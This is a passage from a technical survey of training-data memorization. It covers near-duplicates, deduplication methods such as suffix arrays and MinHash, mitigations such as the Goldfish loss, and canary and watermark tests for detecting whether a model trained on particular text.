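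Near-duplicates complicate the previous section's results for naturally repeated text, because a passage that seems to have been memorized after ten copies may in effect have had many more. In the Pile, which Carlini and colleagues used to test GPT-Neo, almost 30% of repeated passages have at least one near-duplicate with no more than four tokens replaced, and about 10% have as many near-duplicates as exact copies.

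### Passages completed after removal

Near-duplicates are also central to a dispute over whether a model can recite text that was never in its training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) first trained models with 350 million to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded when it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-weight model did so for 151,598 documents.

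The researchers then deleted these 50-token passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. Under the mildest rule, they deleted only exact copies, and the new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages. Under the strictest rule, they deleted any 50-token stretch that shared five or more consecutive tokens with one of the passages, and the models still completed about 1% of them.

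Liu and colleagues searched the remaining training data for text similar to a few randomly chosen passages that the models could still complete, and found near-duplicates of every one. A copy with one changed word is no longer an exact match, so the mildest rule leaves it in. As the rules became stricter, famous quotations and similar texts dropped out, and more of what remained followed simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case of a model composing a distinctive passage without a similar text or an obvious pattern to work from.

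They then produced the effect deliberately. They took recent texts that the models could not have trained on, including part of a *New York Times* article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, and made up to 2,000 altered versions of each. Further training on these versions taught several models to reproduce the originals. Even a model with half a billion weights reproduced one text when about half the tokens in every version were random. Randomly switching letters between upper and lower case, which turns the same words into different tokens, also worked. Cutting a text into 25-token pieces surrounded by random tokens mostly failed.

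Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, replicated the finding during the full training of a model with 1.5 billion weights, rather than a short second round of training. The model completed 74.4% of the test passages exactly, though none had appeared word for word in its training data.

Cooper and colleagues disagree that such results show extraction to be an unreliable sign of memorization. They count near-duplicates as training data, and point out that Liu and colleagues did not exclude near-duplicates from the passages they treated as unseen. On this view, a model that completes a deleted passage from near-duplicates has memorized it in the ordinary way.

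The two groups largely agree about what happened. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their altered versions clearly contained information about the original texts, and they mainly criticize the rule that defines membership by exact overlap. The objection is convincing for the 40% and for the altered articles. It does not explain the Roman numerals, which a model can continue without having seen a near-duplicate. However, a comparison with similar unseen text would show that such sequences are easy to predict.

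A long, distinctive match between a model's output and someone's writing is therefore good evidence that the model trained on that writing in some form, but weaker evidence that it trained on one particular page. A developer could truthfully say that the original article was never in the training data even if the model learned it from slightly altered copies.

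## How deduplication works and how much it prevents

Deleting exact duplicates will not always stop a model from reciting a passage if it can learn the passage from slightly altered copies. Developers therefore combine several methods. The simplest is hashing. A program computes a short code from each document's text and deletes any document whose code it already has. Hashing is fast, but changing a single comma produces a different code, so the program misses near-identical documents. It also misses a paragraph copied into an otherwise new page.

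### Finding repeated passages with a suffix array

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, describe a way to find every long passage that occurs more than once, wherever it is. Their software joins all the documents into one sequence and sorts its suffixes. (A suffix here is everything from a given position to the end of the sequence, not the second half of a test passage.) The word "banana", for example, has six suffixes, which sort alphabetically like this:

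a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana

The suffix array of "banana" lists the starting positions of its alphabetically sorted suffixes: 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3. Sorting puts suffixes with the same beginning next to each other. Here "ana" and "anana" are neighbours that both begin with "ana", so "ana" occurs at positions 4 and 2. To deduplicate a dataset, the program goes down the list once, looks for neighbours that share their first 50 tokens, and deletes the shared passage from one of the two documents.

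Matches of fewer than ten tokens are very common in ordinary text. Lee and colleagues checked matches of 25 tokens by hand, found none that were coincidental, and doubled the length to 50 tokens to be safe. Building the array for C4, the 350-gigabyte web collection, took less than 12 hours on one large machine.

### Finding similar documents with MinHash

A suffix array misses pages that differ in a word or two on every line. C4 contains many of these, such as airline pages that differ only in the cities, the months and the number of weekly flights. MinHash finds them by comparing whole documents. It first breaks each document into 5-grams, which are overlapping runs of five words. The Jaccard similarity of two documents is then:

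s = (5-grams found in both documents) / (5-grams found in at least one of them)

A 100-word text has 96 5-grams, and replacing one word in the middle changes five of them. The two versions share 91 of their 101 distinct 5-grams, so s is 0.90. With four replacements spaced well apart, s falls to 76/116, or 0.66.

Calculating s for every pair among billions of documents would take far too long, so MinHash uses hash functions to find pairs that are likely to be similar. A hash function gives each 5-gram an effectively random number, and the program records the smallest number in each document. Every 5-gram in the two documents is equally likely to have the smallest number overall, so the probability that this 5-gram is in both documents, making their recorded numbers agree, is s. The program repeats this with many hash functions and divides each document's recorded numbers into b bands of r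 numbers each. It treats two documents as a possible match if they agree on every number in at least one band.

One band agrees with probability sʳ, so all b bands fail to agree with probability (1 − sʳ)ᵇ. The chance of detecting the pair is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

Lee and colleagues used 450 bands of 20. At s = 0.8, a given band matches about 1.2% of the time, but across all 450 bands the program catches 99.5% of pairs. At s = 0.6, it catches 1.6%. The last column of the table shows a setting that needs less computation, from *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), which describes a widely used open collection of web text.

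| Jaccard similarity | Caught with 450 bands of 20 | Caught with 14 bands of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 1.6% | 21% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 56% |
| 0.8 | 99.5% | 92% |
| 0.9 | almost 100% | over 99.9% |

The smaller setting needs 112 numbers per document instead of 9,000, but it separates near-duplicates from other documents less sharply. Lee and colleagues also checked each possible match with slower, more exact comparisons, including a count of the edits needed to turn one document into the other. The program then groups the matches into clusters and keeps one document from each. A cluster can include two documents that are not very similar if both match a third.

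### Comparing pictures and meanings

Resizing or recompressing a picture changes most of its pixel values, so image deduplication usually compares embeddings, the numerical summaries that networks such as CLIP produce. Two pictures with very similar embeddings count as duplicates.

CLIP learned from captions, and its embeddings mostly reflect what a caption would mention. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), its developers at OpenAI tried using these embeddings to find duplicates, but different soccer balls and different flowers of the same species came out as almost identical, while some real near-duplicates did not. So they trained a separate network to detect duplicates.

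Text embeddings can find pages that express the same content in different words. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a pipeline that first removes pages with similar wording and then pages with similar meaning. It also reports that the same similarity score can mean very different things in different embedding models, so each model needs its own cut-off.

Removing paraphrases may do little to prevent recitation, since shared wording mattered far more than shared meaning in the small models that Shilov and colleagues tested. But *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that, as models become more capable, texts with the same meaning change the weights in increasingly similar ways. That could make paraphrases a larger concern in big models, though the finding is about redundant training, not recitation.

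### Duplicates in early text collections

Lee and colleagues applied both their methods to four standard collections. The table's last column is about the validation set, the text developers hold back from training to test the model.

| Collection | Documents that are near-duplicates | Tokens in repeated 50-token passages | Validation documents with a near-duplicate in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
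| C4 (web pages) | 3.0% | 7.2% | 4.6% |
| RealNews (news articles) | 13.6% | 19.4% | 14.4% |
| LM1B (sentences from news) | 4.9% | 0.8% | 4.9% |
| Wiki-40B (English Wikipedia) | 0.4% | 2.8% | 0.7% |

The developers of C4 and RealNews had already removed some duplicates by hashing. LM1B has few repeated passages because most of its sentences are shorter than 50 tokens.

Most clusters of near-duplicates in C4 contained only two pages, but one contained 250,933. A garbled 61-word text about wedding decorations occurred 61,036 times, and a notice about downloading "HD wallpaper" occurred 40,340 times. Software that fills in templates produced much of the near-duplicated text, such as pages offering parking near a named restaurant.

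To measure the effect on recitation, Lee and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 billion weights each, one on the original C4 and one on each deduplicated version. They generated 100,000 texts from each model without a prompt and measured the share of tokens that belonged to an exact 50-token copy of training text. After one epoch, the share was 1.93% for the original data, 0.19% after MinHash and 0.14% after removing repeated passages. The often-quoted tenfold reduction comes from these results. Kandpal and colleagues later found a twentyfold reduction with a different measure.

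The reduction was smaller when the researchers supplied a prompt. Given the first 32 tokens of a duplicated training document, the model trained on the original data closely reproduced the continuation more than 40% of the time. The two models trained on deduplicated data did so less often, but still more often than when the prompt came from a document with no duplicates.

Duplicates also distort test scores. Researchers often report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between. Transformer-XL, an earlier model trained on LM1B, had a perplexity of 10.1 on validation sentences with a near-duplicate in the training data and 23.6 on those without. Its official score was 21.8. The distortion is small here, but it favours models that memorize more, so a developer who picks the model with the best score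 may pick the one that memorizes most.

### Deduplicating image collections

OpenAI had a similar problem with early versions of DALL·E 2, an image generator it released in 2022. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that staff generated pictures from 50,000 training captions and found a few hundred copies of training images. Nearly all were simple graphics with many near-duplicates in the data. A typical one was a drawing of a clock, which appeared in the training data showing one o'clock, two o'clock and so on.

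OpenAI sorted the images into 1,024 clusters by similarity and compared only images in the same cluster, because comparing every pair would have meant many quadrillions of comparisons. If the clusters are of similar size, this cuts the work roughly a thousandfold. In a test on part of the data, the method found 85% of duplicate pairs and missed the rest because the two images were in different clusters. Repeating the process with five different clusterings raised the figure to 97%.

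Deduplication removed almost a quarter of the images. OpenAI's staff worried that this might make the model worse at, for instance, telling the time on a clock, but human judges slightly preferred the new model's pictures. When OpenAI repeated the test with the 50,000 captions, it found no copies, even when it compared each new picture with the whole training set.

The test found no copies in 50,000 attempts, so the true rate for such captions is probably below 0.006%. But it seems to have generated one picture per caption, whereas Carlini, Hayes and colleagues generated 500 per caption in their search of Stable Diffusion. The test also checked for similarity between whole images, so it could have missed a copied background or object.

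Nobody had removed the duplicates from LAION-2B, the source of Stable Diffusion's training images. Webster, Simon and colleagues (2023), in *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B*, compressed the CLIP embeddings of its 2 billion images so that an ordinary computer with 32 gigabytes of memory could search them in a few days. They found about 700 million duplicates, a third of the collection. About 9% of these were probably not duplicates, but Webster later reported that around 500 million were identical files.

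Copying fell in models trained on deduplicated images, but it didn't stop. Besides the copies from Stable Diffusion 2, Webster extracted 2 exact copies and 15 template copies from DeepFloyd IF, whose developers had also removed duplicates. Deduplication has to happen before training to have this effect. OpenJourney, which other developers made by further training the first Stable Diffusion on new pictures, still produced 73 exact copies.

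### Open datasets in 2025 and 2026

Recent pipelines use the same methods on much larger collections. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives unusually complete figures. The model's developers started with 38.7 billion filtered web pages. Hashing removed two thirds of them, leaving 12.8 billion, and MinHash reduced these to 9.8 billion. A suffix-array method then deleted repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, which made up 14% of the remaining text.

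The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model announced in November 2026, describes deduplicating all the data sources together, first with hashing, then with MinHash, then with an edit-based comparison. When two documents match, the software keeps the one from the preferred source. To save time, the developers skipped the last check for some very long documents and very repetitive clusters, accepting that this would remove some pages that were not duplicates.

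More deduplication does not always produce a better model. The team that built the FineWeb dataset initially removed near-duplicates across all 96 of its web snapshots, which the non-profit Common Crawl had taken over a decade. They worked backwards from the newest snapshot, so an old page was kept only if no later snapshot contained anything similar. This removed up to 90% of the oldest snapshots, yet test models trained on the result were hardly better than models trained without deduplication.

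To find out why, they trained one model on the text that deduplication had left in a 2013 snapshot and another on the text it had removed, which they first deduplicated separately. The model trained on the removed text did better. The text left in the snapshot contained more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages. Good pages tend to stay online, so a page that appears in only one snapshot is more likely to be junk.

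The FineWeb developers therefore deduplicated each snapshot separately, which improved the models but left many copies in the data. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which uses a collection of state-media articles built from FineWeb, keeping only the latest version of each web address reduced the English articles from 79 million to 21 million. *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports that a full MinHash search would remove 85% of the documents in its finished dataset, although models trained on that dataset performed well.

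Other developers remove duplicates across the whole dataset and then put some repetition back, which *FineWeb2* (2025) calls rehydration. Its software records how many near-duplicates each kept page had. Quality filters rejected unusually large shares of the pages with no duplicates and the pages with the most, so the developers repeated pages from the groups in between up to ten times. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a collection of European Portuguese pages, provides similar repetition weights and caps them for the largest clusters of duplicates, which are often spam or boilerplate.

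Olmo 3's developers estimated the quality of web pages directly and repeated the best ones up to seven times. They also drew 152 billion training tokens from about 34 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, so the average page appeared more than four times. A dataset described as deduplicated may therefore contain many repeats, some left over from deduplication and some added deliberately.

### What survives deduplication

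Deduplication cannot guarantee privacy, because items that occur only once stay in the data and a model can still memorize some of them, as Imagen did with three unusual images. Lee and colleagues note that passwords and medical records should not be in training data at all.

Deduplication also misses near-duplicates that fall below the cut-off. The earlier 100-word text with four evenly spaced replacements has no unchanged run of 50 tokens, so the suffix array misses it. Its Jaccard similarity is 0.66, so MinHash has only a 9% chance of flagging it even with 450 bands, and the follow-up check would then reject the match. But Shilov and colleagues found that a model learns the original nearly as well from versions with this many changes as from exact copies. Image deduplication misses shop templates because they also fall below the cut-off.

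Quotations are even harder to catch with MinHash. Suppose two 1,000-word essays both quote the first stanza of "The Raven", which has 57 words. The essays share only 53 of about 1,900 5-grams, a similarity of 0.03. A suffix array with a 50-token minimum match length would find the stanza, but Olmo 3's 500-byte minimum would miss it because the stanza is only a little over 300 bytes. Thousands of essays could therefore each add a copy to the training data. Deleting the stanza from all but one essay would also damage the others. Lee and colleagues raise a related concern that the software may delete a source credit that recurs across documents but leave the text it belongs to.

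Deduplication also misses copies in large datasets because developers split these datasets into parts, called shards, and search each one separately. Olmo 3's developers used 32 shards for MinHash. If pages are assigned to shards at random, two near-duplicates have only a 1 in 32 chance of being in the same shard, so most pairs survive. A cluster of 1,000 near-duplicates shrinks to about 32, one per shard. The method removes the extreme repetition that causes the most recitation but leaves moderate repetition.

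Extra epochs add repetition to any dataset, even a deduplicated one. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, a second epoch raised the share of copied tokens from 0.19% to 0.26% in the model trained on data deduplicated with MinHash, and from 0.14% to 0.17% in the one trained on data with repeated passages removed. Olmo 3's sevenfold repetition is probably too little to cause much recitation by itself. In the Hubble experiment, clear recitation of Wikipedia passages took 16 copies among 100 billion tokens, and Olmo 3 trained on far more text, about 6 trillion tokens.

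### Does repetition make models worse?

A second reason to remove duplicates is that training on the same text again may waste effort or do harm. According to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025), Hernandez and colleagues found that duplicates can make training unstable and lead to overfitting, meaning that a model fits its training data at the expense of new text. Two results from image models are consistent with this. OpenAI's human judges preferred the model trained on fewer images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) reports a negligible loss of performance after removing about half the images in LAION-400M, a smaller collection, because they were duplicates or close in meaning.

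In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff and colleagues found that repeating a whole dataset a few times does little harm. In one experiment, small models trained on only 100 million tokens reached their lowest loss after 59 epochs, whether or not the researchers had deduplicated the data first. Olmo 3's developers concluded from this work that the benefit of repetition shrinks quickly after a handful of passes, and they limited repetition to between four and seven times.

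These results are compatible because duplicates and epochs repeat text differently. An extra epoch repeats every page once, whereas web duplicates can give a wallpaper notice 40,000 times the weight of an ordinary page, so the model spends part of its training on text it can learn nothing more from. The FineWeb developers suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of pages, and that removing pages from clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm.

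Choosing the number of epochs that gives the lowest loss doesn't account for memorization, since training for 59 epochs also repeats any phone numbers in the data 59 times. A developer who also wants to limit recitation may therefore have to accept slightly lower quality or find a way to repeat text without teaching the model to recite it.

### Skipping tokens and filtering output

The Goldfish loss, introduced in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024), is meant to reduce memorization by leaving some tokens out of the training loss. The model still receives these tokens as context for later ones, but it is not trained to predict them. When it generates the passage, it has to guess each skipped token, and a wrong guess can lead it away from the original. Training must skip the same tokens in every copy of a passage, or the model would learn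 from one copy what was skipped in another.

*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) compares the Goldfish loss with ordinary training on books from Project Gutenberg. It measures copying with Rouge-L, which is based on the longest series of tokens that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. A perfect copy scores 1. After 128 exposures, an ordinary model with 8 billion weights scored above 0.95 on most 500-token continuations. Models trained with the Goldfish loss stayed below 0.4, even though the loss skipped only 2% of tokens. They did about as well as ordinary models on standard tests. *Apertus* reports a similar result for finished models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Both scored about 0.18, no higher than for unrelated books, however often the passages had appeared in training.

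The method probably protects long passages better than short ones. If the software skips 2% of tokens, a 500-token continuation contains about ten skipped tokens, while a 50-token continuation contains one on average. If the skips are random, 36% of 50-token continuations contain none. Near-duplicates could also weaken the protection if a changed word alters which tokens the software skips.

Developers can also act after training. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways to do so, including MemFree, a filter that stops a model from producing token sequences found in its training data. It works on existing models, but it needs an index of the training data and blocks licences and quotations that users may want. If the filter blocks one word, the model may choose a synonym and continue with a close paraphrase.

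Hakimi and colleagues instead edited the weights to suppress particular passages. They tested this on 634 continuations that an open model with 7 billion weights could reproduce closely. After their main edit, which changed at most five small parts of the network per passage, 24% of the continuations still appeared in at least one of 21 attempts that used different decoding methods.

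## Canaries: planted strings that measure memorization

Ordinary text makes it difficult to measure whether deduplication or a new training method reduces memorization. A model may have a low loss on a passage simply because the passage is easy to predict. For example, any decent model of English gives "Mary had a little lamb" a higher probability than "correct horse battery staple", even if its training data included the second phrase but not the first.

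A canary, a random string planted in the training data, avoids this problem. Knowledge of English or of the world doesn't help a model predict a random nine-digit number. The model may still assign higher probabilities to some numbers, such as 123456789, but this doesn't favour the planted number, because it was chosen at random. The unplanted numbers therefore serve as controls.

### Exposure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, turned this idea into a standard test. The tester chooses a format, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits, fills in the digits at random, and adds the sentence to the training data one or more times. After training, the tester computes the probability that the model gives to the sentence with each possible number, and ranks the numbers from most to least probable. The canary's exposure, in bits, is:

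exposure = log₂(number of possibilities) − log₂(rank)

Nine digits allow a billion possibilities, and log₂ 1,000,000,000 is about 29.9. Halving the rank adds one bit. The last column of the table gives the chance that a model would rank the number at least this high if it had never trained on it.

| Rank of the planted number | Exposure | Chance without training on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 | 1 in a billion |
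| 1,000 | 19.9 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 500,000,000 | 1.0 | 1 in 2 |

Carlini and colleagues planted a sentence containing the number 281265017 in a 5-megabyte collection of financial news and trained a small network on the collection. The network gave the planted sentence a higher probability than versions with other numbers, about 15 times that of the second-ranked version. The numbers ranked second and third, 281265117 and 281265011, each differ from the planted number in a single digit.

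A canary can rank first even if the model would not normally output it. In this network, the most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0, but the planted number started with 2, so greedy decoding would not have produced it. In a similar experiment, the researchers planted one sentence containing the social security number 078-05-1120. Greedy decoding completed the number once the prompt included its first few digits.

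Longer secrets have too many possible values to rank one by one, so the tester can score a random sample of alternatives instead. If none of 1,000 alternatives is more probable than the canary, its exposure is probably around 10 bits or more, but the tester cannot tell from the sample how much more. To estimate higher exposures, Carlini and colleagues fitted a curve to the sampled scores and extrapolated, which is accurate only if the curve still fits beyond the range of the samples.

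The test lets developers compare training methods. Carlini and colleagues trained two networks to nearly the same accuracy with different settings. One memorized a canary with nine copies so strongly that the researchers could extract it, while the other memorized much less. They also tested Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails and was trained on millions of people's emails. Each canary was a phrase with up to three random words in the middle. With 10,000 copies among a billion training sequences, exposure reached only about 10, so roughly one alternative phrase in 1,000 was just as probable. A single copy had no measurable effect. By contrast, a translation system trained on only 100,000 sentence pairs fully memorized a canary with four copies.

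### Evidence for text owners

Writers and publishers can also plant canaries to show that a developer trained on their work. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) explains why published text alone is harder to use as evidence. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked Harry Potter's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model might give the first book a higher probability than the same text with "Leo Osborne" in it, but this would not prove that it had trained on the book, because reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan pages also use the published name. Publication changed the rest of the web, so the unpublished version is no longer a fair control.

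A meaningless string hidden in a page's code avoids this problem as long as nobody copies it elsewhere. Suppose the owner draws the string at random from N possibilities. However a model that never trained on the string ranks those possibilities, only k of them can be in its top k, so the probability that the owner's string is among them is at most k/N. To keep the risk of a false accusation to 1%, the owner therefore needs the string to rank in the top 1%. The owner doesn't need to know what else the model trained on or how it was trained.

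*Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) applies this reasoning to whole collections. The owner adds the same random string to every document, then compares the model's average loss on that string with its loss on many other random strings. In small models, the string became easier to detect as more documents carried it, but this effect levelled off at about 200 documents. Longer strings were easier to detect because their average loss varies less by chance.

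To test the method on a large model, the researchers looked for strings that were already in the training data of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights. They used hashes, which look like random strings of digits and letters and which programmers often post on question-and-answer sites. Detection became reliable at about 90 occurrences, with a threshold that should give a false alarm less than 5% of the time. One hash of 128 characters stood out by ten standard deviations after only 12 occurrences, whereas hashes of 32 characters gave strong signals only after more than 100. Two long hashes gave weak signals despite many occurrences, because their copies were concentrated in the same document and so appeared in few separate training updates.

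Wei and colleagues also tested a mark that adds no text. It replaces some letters with identical-looking characters from other alphabets. Readers cannot see the change, but it alters the tokens. These marks weaken one another when several owners use them, because the model then trains on many of the altered spellings. Random strings did not interfere with one another in this way.

Mapmakers used to add fictitious streets to catch people who copied their maps. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues applied this idea to books in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024). They had a language model write artificial passages, inserted each into a different public-domain book between 1 and 1,000 times, and added the books to the training data of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion weights. They scored memorization with the same kind of AUC as in the tests of altered copies, comparing the inserted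 passages with similar unused ones.

| Copies in the book | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

Only long traps with very many copies were clearly detectable. Even with 1,000 copies of a 100-token trap, an unused passage would score better than a planted one a quarter of the time, so a single trap is weak evidence. Zhang and colleagues add that the method doesn't limit the rate of false accusations. An owner could limit it by generating many traps the same way, publishing one at random, and ranking it against the others.

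The gap between the 1,000 copies needed in CroissantLLM and the 90 in BLOOM is smaller relative to the amount of training data. CroissantLLM was trained on each book twice, so the most repeated traps appeared 2,000 times in 3 trillion tokens, or about 0.7 times per billion. Ninety occurrences in BLOOM's 341 billion tokens are about 0.3 per billion. BLOOM also has more than 100 times as many weights as CroissantLLM, which should make memorization easier.

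Both methods have a practical limit: the owner needs the model's token probabilities, which commercial services may not provide.

### Benchmark canary strings

Creators of benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, also plant strings to help developers find test files and keep them out of training data. BIG-bench, a large public collection of test tasks, includes a fixed random identifier in its files for this purpose. Users have reported that GPT-4's base model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could recite this identifier.

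The identifier is far too long to guess, so a model that recites it must have trained on at least one page that contained it. But that page may not have contained any test questions, because people also quote the identifier in software documentation and in discussions of whether models have trained on the benchmark. A model that fails to recite the identifier may still have trained on the test questions. If someone reposts the questions and answers without the identifier, a filter that searches for it will leave that page in the training data.

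A model may gain little from training on a benchmark's answers. Bordt and Pawelczyk planted benchmark questions with their correct answers in the training data of a model with 1.5 billion weights. Four repetitions of each question raised the model's score on those questions by about one percentage point, and 144 repetitions raised it by 19 points.

Randomness in the questions themselves would be more direct evidence than an identifier beside them. In *STAMP Your Content* (2025), the creator of a benchmark has a language model rephrase it several times, each time with a different secret key that slightly favours certain words. The creator publishes one version and later checks whether it is more predictable to a model than the private ones. The researchers tested this by further training a model with 1 billion weights on 6.7 billion tokens that included a single copy of each test set. Their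 method detected more of the test sets than two earlier methods, which detected one and two respectively.

### Type, context and neighbours

The result of a canary test depends heavily on the kind of text used as the canary. In the same 2025 training run, Bordt and Pawelczyk compared canaries made of rare tokens, model-generated text, and random tokens. The model memorized rare tokens most easily and random tokens least. Increasing the copies of a rare-token canary from 1 to 16 only doubled the measured privacy risk.

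The text around a secret can matter more for memorization than the number of copies. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) studied this in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a particular task. Each training example paired a request with a reply, and the model learned to predict only the reply. One task was to classify questions from bank customers. The canaries were questions that contained an invented customer name, and their replies always included a four-digit code assigned to that customer.

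In one version, the request also contained the code. After 64 repetitions, the model could not recall the codes when the researchers hid them in the request, and median exposure stayed below 1.2. When the researchers put a different code in the request, the model copied that one. In the other version, the request never contained the code, and median exposure reached its maximum of 13.3 after 16 repetitions.

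This is probably because a model that can copy the code already predicts each digit well, so training on it changes the weights very little. An intermediate experiment supports this explanation: when the request contained the code in a disguised form, such as a series of fruit names, exposure generally fell between the other two results. A canary test that hides the secret during training could therefore greatly overestimate the risk for records where the model can copy the secret.

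A canary's exposure also depends on the other canaries in the data. The researchers fine-tuned a model that handles both pictures and text, and the median exposure of single-copy canaries rose from 4.1 to 7.0 when they added other canaries with 8 and 16 copies. The model may learn the general format from the heavily repeated canaries and then need to learn only the code from the rare ones. But when the researchers added 512 different single-copy canaries to a text model's data, in a check they ran only once, exposure didn't rise, so repeating the format does not seem to be enough.

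### Timing

Hubble's inserted passages were memorized most strongly when their copies came late in training. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the effect of timing depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights. They placed eight copies of each canary in the first, middle or last fifth of fine-tuning, and kept the codes out of the requests. The table shows median exposure for a model with 20 billion weights.

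| Position of the eight copies | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 3.7 | 8.8 |
| Middle fifth | 8.7 | 8.2 |
| Last fifth | 13.3 | 1.3 |

With a constant learning rate, the model had less time to forget the late copies. With a falling rate, the last copies arrived when updates were tiny, so the model barely learned them. Developers commonly lower the learning rate during training, so placing sensitive text early, as the Hubble paper recommends, could make memorization worse under some schedules.

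Schwarzschild and colleagues report that a few copies of a canary very late in training sometimes left a stronger trace than many more copies earlier. Spacing also matters. In the model for pictures and text, two copies 125 updates apart produced higher exposure than two copies 16 updates apart, even when the final copy came at about the same time. The learning rate was falling in that experiment, so part of the reason may be that, with the wider gap, the earlier copy came when updates were larger.

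### From exposure to extraction

High exposure doesn't guarantee that a secret can be extracted from the model. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured both exposure and extraction in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 2 billion weights on data containing 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing 1 to 50 times. They then prompted the models with the text before each address or number.

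With 10 copies, greedy decoding recovered 88% of the items from Gemma 2 and 64% from Llama 3.2, but almost none from Gemma 3. With 50 copies, it recovered 62% from Gemma 3. The training ran for three epochs, so each model processed every copy three times. Because the items differed between copy counts, the researchers repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 with the same 50 items at every count. The share they extracted rose from zero with one copy to 36% with five and 90% with ten.

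Exposure only moderately predicted which items the researchers could extract. An extracted item had higher exposure than an unextracted one in about 69% of comparisons. Noor and colleagues therefore recommend testing extraction directly when the concern is whether someone could recover private data.

They also tried differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can change the weights and adds random noise to each update. It prevented all extraction in their tests, even with 50 copies, but it made the models worse at their tasks. Llama 3.2's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 79% to 47%. Limiting the influence of each example without adding noise was less reliable. It delayed extraction in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, but at 50 copies they extracted more items from Gemma 3 with the limit than without it.

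### Do canaries predict the recall of ordinary text?

Canaries are deliberately unusual, and unusual strings tend to be easier to detect after training. Among the 100-token traps with 1,000 copies, those that were hardest for another model to predict had a detection score of about 0.8, compared with 0.65 for the easiest. In Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiment, a rare-token canary was detectable after a single appearance, but ordinary text that appeared once gave no signal. Such canaries are useful for finding the worst case, but they would exaggerate the risk for an average page.

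But ordinary text can be easier for a model to recite than a random string, because the model already predicts many of the words and has less to memorize. It can also learn ordinary text from quotations and near-duplicates, which a random string lacks.

However, ordinary text is not always easier to detect. Meeus and colleagues repeated real 50-token excerpts 100 times in the books they came from and got a score of 0.49, no better than for artificial traps of the same length. Hubble's randomly repeated book extracts and biographies are a better guide to ordinary text than random digits. Canaries are more reliable for comparing two ways of training the same model, since any bias from the choice of string affects both.

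### Losing canaries to deduplication

Canaries with many copies are easier to detect, but also easier for deduplication software to find. As with quotations, hashing and MinHash would usually miss a short string that recurs in different articles. But a suffix array with a 50-token minimum could reduce 1,000 copies of a 100-token trap to one, and a single copy was barely detectable in the trap experiment.

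Owners can respond by altering the copies slightly, since a model can learn a passage from near-duplicates. Shilov and colleagues suggest spacing the changes evenly. Replacing one token in every block of 25 leaves no unchanged run longer than 48 tokens, so a search for 50-token matches finds nothing. Replacing four tokens at random positions would still leave some copies sharing a longer run, and the researchers needed about eight such replacements to get the same protection.

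A developer who knows what to look for can still remove a canary. Meeus and colleagues hid one in an invisible part of a web page and confirmed that an ordinary crawler collected it, but a program that keeps only visible text would drop the canary and keep the article. A model that shows no sign of the canary may therefore still have been trained on the article.

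## When a verbatim output proves memorization

A tester who uses a canary knows which other numbers the random draw could have produced, and can use them as controls. Ordinary text has no such ready-made controls, so when a model reproduces a sentence from a novel, someone has to estimate how likely the model was to write that sentence without having trained on the novel. If the match is a short, common phrase, the model may have been quite likely to write it anyway, in which case the match doesn't prove memorization.

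### From GPT-2 to extraction probabilities

The first study to extract training data from a large language model was *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), in which Carlini, Tramèr and others tested OpenAI's GPT-2. They called a string extractable if some prompt made it the model's most probable continuation. They acknowledged in a footnote that this definition has absurd consequences, since a capable model will repeat any sentence a user asks it to, whether or not it trained on that sentence. They avoided such cases by using only short prompts.

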